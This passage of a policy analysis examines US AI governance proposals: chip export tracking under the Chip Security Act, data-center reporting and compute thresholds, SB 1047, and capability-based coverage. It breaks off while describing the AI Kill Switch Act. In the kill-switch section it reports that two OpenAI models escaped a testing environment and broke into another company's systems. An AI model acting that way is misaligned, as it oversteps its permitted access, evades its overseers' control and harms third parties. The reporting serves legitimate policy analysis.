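- the customer's name and, where relevant, internet address
- the place where the customer will use the product
- the people who ultimately own the customer

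Sellers would keep these records and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. They would also report to the office on how they were following the rules, but the bill does not require them to send it a full customer list.

These rules apply to cloud companies of any size. The definition covers any business that provides processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software, so a small web host would have to collect ownership details from a customer such as a bakery in Toronto. The chip categories are also broad. The bill borrows four export-control classifications, and one of them, 3A001, includes radiation-hardened chips and high-speed signal converters that have little to do with training language models.

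The rules are also too narrow. The bill counts any entity organized under US law as a US person, whoever owns it. A foreign buyer that sets up a company in Delaware would therefore avoid the checks, including the question about ownership that might have revealed its foreign ownership. A seller's record also shows only where a customer intends to use a chip. This is one reason for proposals such as the Chip Security Act, which would check a chip's location after export.

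The bill would allow the office to review a model before release. The office would first design an evaluation limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The developer would run it and send in the results with written notice of its plans. The office could then begin a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. If it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce one of those risks, it could prohibit release. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce.

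The office's review is optional, and the text does not expressly require a developer to hold back a model during the 90 days. Later regulations could set such a waiting period. Without one, a company could release a model the day after sending its notice, which is a serious weakness if anyone can download the model's parameters.

Anyone who knowingly releases a prohibited model faces up to ten years in prison. Any other violation carries a fine of up to $1 million a day. The same maximum applies to developers that skip an evaluation and data center owners that fail to file an address.

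### What 10^20 operations per second includes

S. 5616 sets its data center threshold at the same speed as the executive order's threshold for clusters, about 100,000 H100s at 10^15 operations per second each. Running at peak speed, such a facility would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

At 40% utilization the same run takes about 29 days. Smaller facilities can do it too if the developer is willing to wait.

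| Chips in one place | Days to reach 10^26 at 40% utilization | Must the owner report? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | No |
| 29,000 | 100 | No |
| 50,000 | 58 | No |
| 100,000 | 29 | Yes |
| 500,000 | 6 | Yes |

The model threshold and the data center threshold do not match. A developer with 50,000 chips could train a covered model in two months without the building's owner having to report it. The same would be true of a company that put 60,000 chips in each of two towns and linked them. To include every facility that could reach 10^26 operations in 100 days, the data center threshold would have to fall to about 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second. That would bring in more owners, but none of them would be small, because the chips alone for a site with 29,000 H100s cost about $725 million.

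The threshold is also ambiguous, because S. 5616 refers to a theoretical maximum without specifying the number format or whether to assume "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications where one of the numbers is zero. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and chip makers often quote a speed that assumes sparsity, which doubles the figure again. Depending on how an owner counted, 10^20 operations per second could mean 100,000 H100s or only 25,000. Both numbers would fall with the next, faster generation of chips.

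### Checking large customers under SB 1047

California's SB 1047 had already tried another way of watching data centers. It applied to operators of computing clusters with the same capacity, 10^20 operations per second, but their main duty arose when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator then had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and why it wanted the cluster, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. Operators had to keep records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request. They also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models.

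These checks were better targeted than those in S. 5616. They applied to American customers as well as foreign ones, and they exempted customers who would not use 10^26 operations, such as a Toronto bakery with a website.

SB 1047's rules for cloud operators would have been difficult to apply to a customer who rented in stages. A customer using 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization performs about 10^25 operations in a month, and the operator would have had to decide whether ten such months amounted to one training run. A customer could also have split a run between two cloud companies, each of which would have seen only half of it. An agency that received reports from both might have noticed, but the bill left the records with the operators unless the attorney general asked for them.

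Governor Newsom vetoed the bill containing these provisions, and SB 53 has no equivalent provisions. An analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes transparency as its main tool. California therefore still depends largely on what developers publish and report about themselves.

### The Commerce Department's quarterly reports

The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 came closest to a working system. In January of that year, the department had already sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing large models. Under the proposed rule, anyone who planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, within the next six months would have to notify the department by a fixed date each quarter. The department would reply with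 questions on the subjects listed in the executive order, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

The rule applied to individuals and universities as well as companies. It required owners to measure a cluster's speed without sparsity but did not specify the number format. It also raised the minimum link speed between machines for a cluster to be covered, from the executive order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. Anyone who had reported once had to keep filing until they had confirmed for seven quarters in a row that they had nothing to report, so a company that sold its only large cluster would still have to file for almost two more years.

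Because cluster owners and model developers both had to report, the department could have compared their accounts. This works best when they are different companies, since a cloud provider has no obvious reason to help a customer hide a training run. Meta and xAI run their own clusters, however, and a company that wanted to conceal a run could also leave the hardware out of its report. An independent check on these companies would most likely have to come from the seller of the chips. S. 5616 would not have provided one, since its customer checks covered only foreign buyers. The Center for AI Policy's first bill might have, because it included tracking of high-performance chips.

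The department had not finalized the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA, and President Trump revoked the underlying executive order two months later.

### S. 2938: testing now, monitoring perhaps later

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would set up an Energy Department program to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed for the tests, which could include the underlying code, training data and parameters. Nobody could release such a system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, and a court could set it higher, with no upper limit. At the minimum, a company with $20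 billion in annual revenue would pay less than 2% of that revenue for a full year of violation.

The bill requires developers to participate in testing and the department to give them a formal report on the risks, but no clause makes release depend on a good result. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described the bill as stricter than this, requiring testing and approval before deployment.

The bill requires the secretary of energy to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. Among other things, this plan must outline proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage" and of cloud computing, based on how these inputs relate to what the tested systems can do. It must also suggest how rules could keep up with improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of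 capability.

Under S. 2938, the secretary would propose a system for monitoring chips, but Congress would have to pass another law to create it, and engineers would have to determine whether it could work. The secretary must update the plan every year until the program expires after seven years, but Congress would not be required to act on it.

One advantage of this order is that the department would have results from real tests before it designed a monitoring system, and it might learn that some kinds of hardware use are poor indicators of danger. But the program could take up to 90 days to start, which would leave about nine months of testing before the first plan is due. Few developers will release more than a couple of large models in that time.

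The delay also leaves the department without an independent way to find developers. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post written in a personal capacity on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, supports S. 2938 but criticizes it for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. The department could presumably still request information before release, because the bill lets it do so from any developer and defines developers to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run. But it would need to know whom to ask. A registry of large data centers would help the department find these developers, and the bill doesn't create one.

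### Cost and timing

Business groups objected to the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed to require. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) argued that the reports would burden both the companies and the department. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw insufficient justification for reporting so often and asked for annual reports instead.

The department's own estimate makes the objection about cost hard to accept. It expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would need about 333 hours, which would cost $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. That is less than 0.04% of the $140 million that one run of 10^26 operations costs. Even if the estimate were several times too low, the cost would still be small by comparison. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the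 Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy likewise judged the cost minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running the clusters.

Annual reports would also come too late to be of much use. With 100,000 H100s, a company can complete a run of 10^26 operations within a month. It could even start and finish one between quarterly notices. A company that filed on April 15, decided a week later to start a run in May and finished it in early June would not have to report it until July 15. Most companies plan such expensive projects further ahead, which is why the proposed rule covered plans for the next six months.

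### Trade secrets and privacy

A list of data centers, with their capacity and planned training runs, would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. The Defense Production Act, on which the proposed rule relied, prohibits the government from publishing information collected this way unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense. That prohibition doesn't protect the information from hackers. The proposed rule would have companies email their notifications, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform instead.

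S. 5616 would leave the office to write its own procedures for protecting sensitive information. This is probably enough for addresses and owners' names, since a building that uses 70 megawatts is rarely a secret. S. 2938, by contrast, would let the government demand a model's parameters. Registering hardware would require companies to disclose less, so a company worried about trade secrets should prefer it.

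The privacy objection applies mainly to know-your-customer rules, which would give cloud companies more information about who uses their machines. People abroad who rent servers for journalism or political organizing may have good reason not to give their names. S. 5616 calls for privacy protections without specifying any. SB 1047 addressed the objection better because it would have limited data collection to customers using enormous amounts of computing power, hardly any of whom are private individuals.

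The Constitution limits how the government can obtain such records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to contest the demand before complying. A law that gave officials access to cloud companies' customer records would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if it gave the companies that chance.

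### Federal power

The Defense Production Act is meant for studying the industries that defense depends on, so it is debatable whether it covers a permanent duty to report every quarter on safety tests. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but still urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. Legislation such as S. 5616 would settle this question, and a later president could not repeal it without Congress.

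Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the center's 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is government action that stops speech before anyone can hear or read it. If courts treat releasing a model as speech, requiring a permit for release could be a prior restraint. Mowshowitz dismissed the comment as typical of people who object to nearly every bill, without answering the constitutional argument. A better reply, at least for hardware monitoring, is that having to report a large stock of chips doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Congress has also long regulated goods that cross state lines, and AI chips are clearly such goods.

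Critics may still worry about what officials could do with the information, and the 2024 bill gives some grounds for this. If the president declared an AI emergency, the government could have limited access to hardware, seized models' parameters or imposed a general moratorium for up to a year without asking Congress. Such orders are much easier to enforce when the government already knows where the chips are. Mowshowitz replied that a president facing an imminent danger would act anyway, and that it is better to have written rules for doing so. The 2025 version kept emergency powers but provided for compensating innocent parties. A bill can also require reporting without granting emergency powers, as S. 5616 does by requiring data center reports but giving the government no power to shut anything down.

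## The case for making exported chips prove their location

S. 5616 would have recorded where a foreign customer planned to use an AI chip. The Chip Security Act would add a check after the sale that the chip is still where it is supposed to be. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version. On December 8, 2026, congressional negotiators released an annual defense bill that, according to news reports, includes the act. That puts it closer to becoming law than any of the federal bills on frontier models.

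### How chips reach China

The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China but has let American companies sell them more freely in much of Southeast Asia. A buyer there can pass the chips to a second company, which sends them to China. By then, neither the manufacturer nor the department has a routine way of knowing where the chips are.

The sponsors present this mainly as a military problem. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting such chips needs "confidence that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a think tank that favors a hard line on China, argues that Chinese companies smuggle chips because their own are much worse. It quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who estimated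 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading designer, and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, even a modest number of smuggled chips is worth a lot to the buyer.

Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. The best-known estimate is 140,000 in 2024, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. That figure is the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At 40% utilization, 140,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 21 days, while 10,000 would need more than nine months. Both calculations assume that all the chips were H100s working together in one place, which is unlikely for goods that arrive through many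 small networks.

Court cases give firmer evidence that smuggling happens, but they do not show how much. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the Chip Security Act a week later, and Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the bill new urgency. An indictment is only an accusation, but if this one is accurate, sellers cannot always be relied on to check their customers, because the person accused of diverting the chips helped found the seller.

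In a second investigation, US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The 2025 bill's opening section also suggests that reliable checks could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to friendly countries, which should appeal to chip makers. An official who can confirm that 50,000 chips are still in Kuala Lumpur has less reason to refuse a license for the next 50,000. But the bill only asks the secretary of commerce to include any recommendations for looser controls in later reports to Congress.

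### From location checks to "chip security mechanisms"

As introduced, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the secretary of commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before it is exported, moved between foreign countries, or transferred within one. The secretary would also have a year to study stronger measures, including "workload verification", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how a smuggled chip works. If any seemed appropriate, the secretary would have to make them compulsory within another two years.

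A marked-up House draft from July 2025 doubled the first deadline to one year. It also changed the wording from a chip "outfitted with" security mechanisms to one "secured by" them. The change matters because an inspector who visits a warehouse can help secure a chip without adding anything to it.

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version along these lines on March 26, 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. The committee's text defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" and gives examples, including periodic audits at the customer's site. (Firmware is the low-level software built into a device.) Huizenga repeated the definition in June, in an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) that he drafted for the House defense bill. It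 lists these options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body the secretary considers reliable
- location signals, in which a chip answers a message from a trusted server at a known place
- other methods, or combinations, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

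The secretary would choose among them and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A large American cloud company might only have to submit statements about its data center in Malaysia, while an unfamiliar local firm might have to install software that answers location signals. A US company that relies on its own statements must keep continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. A server maker that sells its machines gives up that control, so it could not rely on its own statements.

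| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether the chip has been illegally diverted | Whether the chip has been illegally diverted |
| How far the requirement goes | Every covered chip, using feasible techniques | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as the secretary's own recommendations support |
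| Reporting of problems | Compulsory | Compulsory | Left to the secretary |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if the secretary finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The June amendment changed how far the March requirement goes. The secretary would first spend up to 210 days assessing the available mechanisms, then recommend a set that is effective, technically feasible and affordable. The later requirement would apply only to the extent consistent with those recommendations. A secretary who concluded that location signals cost too much could accept audits and statements instead.

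Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the audits are only "periodic", so a smuggler with enough warning could borrow chips to fill the empty racks. The definition allows the secretary to require surprise visits but doesn't oblige the secretary to do so. Rehman also assumes that the chip industry lobbied for the longer deadlines. The industry did oppose the bill, but it isn't clear from the drafts who asked for which change.

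Accounts of the committee vote differ. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote, in which nobody counts individual votes. Huizenga's announcement, *UNANIMOUS*, gives the result as 42 to 0, as does the official action reproduced on The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. The recorded count is the better evidence. The accounts may differ because committees often take a voice vote and postpone the recorded one until later in the day.

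### Which chips, and what someone must report

The bill covers chips and computers by their export-control classification and sets no compute threshold. The main classifications are 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. The June amendment excludes anything not designed or marketed for data centers, as well as ordinary central processors and switches that mainly route network traffic. The 2025 bill lacked these exclusions, so it could have applied to a powerful enough gaming card.

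The bill applies no matter how many chips a buyer has, so it covers buyers that a compute threshold would exclude. A Canadian university with eight H100s would need about 990 years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilization, yet its chips would be covered. The secretary can vary the requirements, which could keep the burden on such a buyer small.

The main requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would not affect chips that reached their current owners before the rules began. A separate clause allows but does not require the secretary to verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that has been exported. The law would therefore do little about the tens of thousands of chips that smugglers may have moved in 2024.

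The reporting duty changed more than the deadlines did. The 2025 bill would have required a company to report promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Suppose 1,000 chips in Jakarta stop responding to location signals. Their exporter might argue that the lack of a response isn't credible information that any of these things happened. The committee's version closed this gap by requiring a report to the Commerce Department if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. That rule is much better for catching smugglers because they have no reason to supply evidence against themselves. In June, however, Huizenga's amendment provided only that the final rule "may include" such a duty.

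The 2025 version also applied the duty only to those with "a license or other authorization" to export. That could have exempted many sellers, since until November 2026 the department did not require a license for every shipment to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Under the June amendment, the secretary could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip, and could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. This record, the closest thing in the bill to a registry, is optional in every version.

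Breaking these rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which provides for up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. The secretary could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. The waiver seems intended for cases where foreign chips without such checks are widely available and American companies are losing customers to them.

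### Into the defense bill

Huizenga had tried this route in August 2025, when he drafted an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to attach the act to that year's defense bill. The amendment didn't become law. Nvidia, with the White House's support, got negotiators to remove the Gain AI Act, another measure on chip exports, from the same bill.

In 2026 Congress considered the act alongside two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act, led in the Senate by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would limit China's access to the machines and parts it needs to make advanced chips itself, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). The Overwatch Act would make location checks more useful, because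 banning legal sales of a product usually makes smuggling it more profitable.

By July, lawmakers were trying to add all three to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the Chinese government's objections. By the middle of that month, Banks had his act in the Senate version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The Chip Security Act was still only under consideration for the Senate bill in mid-November.

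*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on December 3. Scott was about to lead a public hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lawmakers questioned Huang about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. According to The Business Times, criticism of him from both parties built support for the package.

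The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. The House's copy, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also contains a water projects act and a forestry act. Chip tracking is unlikely to decide many members' votes on such a large bill.

The Business Times reported on December 9 that the House's final version included all three chip acts. Press accounts describe only the acts' purposes, so it is unclear whether the final Chip Security Act keeps the one-year deadline, the choice of mechanisms or the optional reporting duty from the June amendment. Those details will determine how much effect the law has in practice.

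As of December 9, 2026, the bill was not yet law. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it that day, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of South China Morning Post reporting. The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. President Trump would then have to sign it. His administration has resisted some limits on chip exports, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and a veto would block far more than this bill's three chip measures.

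If the June timetable is still in the bill and the president signs it in December, the Commerce Department would have to report on possible mechanisms by July 2027, propose rules by September and finish them by December. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until late 2030, if the department ever required them.

### What the act leaves alone

The FRONTIER Act deals with what a developer's models might do and how the developer manages the danger, while the Chip Security Act deals only with whether someone has moved a chip to a forbidden destination. Forbidden destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the secretary adds. The June amendment does not apply its requirements to chips in the United States, so training a model in Texas would create no duties under the Chip Security Act, however dangerous the model.

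Officials also wouldn't learn much from location checks about training abroad. A data center in Malaysia could lawfully buy 20,000 H100s and rent them to a company in Beijing. Every check would confirm that the chips were in the right place, and at 40% utilization the customer could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five months. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this separately in a November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule restricts exports to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers more likely than most countries to be transit points for smuggling. American companies that file certain reports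 are exempt from the license requirement.

Together the rule and the act would cover where chips are and, in part, who rents them, but not whether anyone has tested the models trained on them. An American ally could use chips in an approved building to build a reckless AI system and still comply with the act.

This narrow purpose has political advantages. Members who disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe can still agree that China's military should not have American chips, and 42 of them did in committee. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act had not advanced beyond referral to two committees. A security argument also doesn't require deciding how capable a model must be before the government should worry about it.

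### Whether it could support wider monitoring

People worried about AI safety have their own reasons to want the act. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute were already asking the government to track large amounts of computing hardware, and a record of exported chips would be a start. If smuggling falls, fewer large training runs can take place where American regulators can't inspect them. Rehman, who supports an international treaty to pause AI development, wants the record to be compulsory because knowing where chips are and who uses them could help verify such a treaty.

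The treaty argument is reasonable, but the record would cover only part of what the parties needed to know. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, Chinese officials would first want to know about clusters in the United States, which the act leaves out. American officials would want to know about clusters in China, but many of the chips there are Chinese-made or already smuggled. The record would be most useful for third countries, where it could reveal a large collection of American chips that neither side had declared.

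Treaty inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. The original bill ordered a study of how to verify chips' workloads, but Huizenga's June amendment no longer mentions it. The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a "kill switch" (a way to disable a chip remotely) or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. This wording doesn't prohibit the secretary from requiring either feature, and a later secretary might look for the power to do so in another law.

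Opponents have mostly focused on harm to American companies. Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) urged Congress to leave chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster says that Nvidia, one of its members, told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Techkoll reports that Huang wants looser controls so that China can buy older American technology and stay dependent on it. That is a reason to oppose sales bans such as the Overwatch Act, but not to oppose checking where a chip goes after a lawful sale.

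Anyone worried about government surveillance could fairly object that governments tend to find new uses for monitoring systems. Once chips can report their location and officials can store the reports, extending the system to data centers in the United States would be cheaper than building a new one. But the June amendment gives the secretary power only over chips that leave the country, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover the rest. Supporters of that law would also need a different justification, since the risk of smuggling to China is a weak reason to monitor a chip that an American company is using at home.

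## The case for defining coverage by capability, cost or company

The Chip Security Act doesn't need a compute threshold because export controls already list the chips it covers. No such list exists for dangerous models, so a bill on frontier AI that drops the 10^26 threshold needs another way to limit its coverage. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 have variously based coverage on a model's capabilities, training cost, revenue and number of users, and on its developer's research spending.

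Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice on this subject in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Nine months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorted possible thresholds into four kinds, each with a precedent from another area of law.

| What the law measures | Example for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Employers with ten or fewer workers need not keep certain injury records |
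| The cost | Compute, or the money spent on it | Some factories need a permit if they can emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules are stricter for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

By default, they advise measuring whatever the law is meant to control. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can use headcount or revenue, while one that fears misuse should look at test results. They also advise considering how early anyone can know the figure, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. They cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them. Many companies then showed no sign of complying.

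On these grounds Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of company size. DeepSeek was a small company when it built an influential model, and Anthropic and OpenAI have few employees for their importance, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. They find test results and real-world impact more promising but not yet practical, because experts disagree about which tests to trust and developers of downloadable models often can't see who uses them. They class training compute as a measure of cost and say it should not be used alone, though it can serve as an easy first filter. This only partly supports critics of compute thresholds, especially as they also suggest that compute may be the best of the cost measures, since sums of money are harder to compare between developers.

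### Capability: the Secure AI Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or Secure AI Act, as S. 5061 on July 21, 2026. It contains no compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks posing "a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety".

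The wording closely follows the 2023 executive order, which covered models that someone could *easily* modify to perform well at such tasks, but Warner's Secure AI Act leaves out "easily". With enough further training, a developer could turn many ordinary models into capable hacking tools, so a literal reading of the bill would cover far more than frontier models. The bill also has no equivalent of the numerical thresholds that the order set for use until officials had worked out technical conditions.

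A provider of a frontier model would have to register it with the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At least 21 days before release, it would also have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's parameters and the software needed to run it. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that the NSA could not stop the release or require changes, and would only offer guidance that the company could ignore.

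A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would set the method for deciding which capabilities count. Its members would come from government, including the NSA and the Treasury, and from outside, including experts who work for AI developers. The bill requires the board to be established within 90 days of enactment and to meet within 120, but sets no deadline for the evaluations. NIST must open the registry by day 90, which could be a month before the board first meets. If the board then took six months to agree on its tests, for about seven months companies would have to decide whether to register based only on the statute's wording. The duty to give the NSA access has no separate start date, so it would apparently apply even earlier.

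### Testing to find out whether testing is required

Even with a finished set of evaluations, the testing requirement would be circular. A company must give the NSA a model for testing only if the model performs well at dangerous tasks, but the company usually has to test the model first to find that out, and the bill doesn't require it to.

Suppose two companies build equally capable models. The first runs a thorough cyberattack evaluation, finds that its model can break into well-defended networks, and must give the NSA access and wait three weeks before release. The second skips the evaluation and releases its model at once. If NIST later decides that the second company broke the law, the attorney general must give it seven days to withdraw the model and provide access before starting an enforcement action. If the company complies, it avoids the fine of at least $100,000 a day, so it faces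 little penalty for skipping the evaluation. If it published the model's parameters, withdrawal won't recover the copies people have already downloaded.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues against capability triggers on the grounds that they would discourage developers from investigating dangerous properties and disclosing what they find. The public depends heavily on developers for information about these risks, so a law with such triggers could leave everyone knowing less than before.

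The incentive is probably weak for the largest companies, which already test for cyber and biological risks and could not easily claim ignorance. It matters more for a newcomer, or for a company whose small model unexpectedly has a dangerous capability. A law could remove most of the circularity by requiring a basic evaluation from every developer above a low, easily measured threshold. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill did this with benchmark scores, but it still relied on a compute threshold of 10^24 operations to decide who had to take the tests. The board could also presume that a new model is covered if it outperforms one already in the registry on public benchmarks, which Warner's bill would allow but not require.

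Another weakness is that test results can be disputed. NIST must let a provider contest the need to register, but King & Spalding found no procedure for resolving disagreements about test results. Such disagreements are likely because a result depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that refuses to write malicious code may write it after an hour of fine-tuning, and the phrase "could be modified" makes the result after fine-tuning the relevant one.

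A capability test also comes too late for duties that start during training, such as guarding the model's parameters. The Secure AI Act mostly avoids this problem by tying its duties to a model's release, but a company could then use a dangerous model internally for a year without registering it.

### "The most advanced capabilities"

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI testing body, to write and update a capability-based definition. Sexton likewise favors a flexible federal definition, although he considers training compute a workable proxy for now. A capability-based definition could set a fixed level of danger or compare models with one another. The EU's AI Act takes the second approach, defining "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models.

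A comparative definition stays narrow because only a few models can be the most advanced at any time. But suppose the best model of 2026 can guide a novice through making a pathogen. By 2028, a dozen companies might offer models that can do the same, and a comparative definition would exclude them because they would not be near the frontier. A definition based on a fixed level of capability would still cover those models, but it would also bring more developers under the law every year.

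In September 2026, Senate negotiators had not publicly settled whether to define coverage by capability, cost or company. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities". Developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also considering letting the secretary of commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

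No more exact definition is available. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the negotiators had published no text. The missing detail matters more here than in Warner's bill, because a company wrongly included could have its product blocked instead of delayed by three weeks. A company with the fifth-best model would want to know whether the government could stop its release before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

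The talks then stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election. In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and this draft was not among them.

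### Cost and revenue: the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) uses dollar figures to define its coverage. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as a response to AI systems that increasingly act on their own.

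The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. It applies when both of these conditions hold:

- Developing the system took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US price of cloud computing, as the secretary of homeland security determines it.
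- A company that offers the system to others earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

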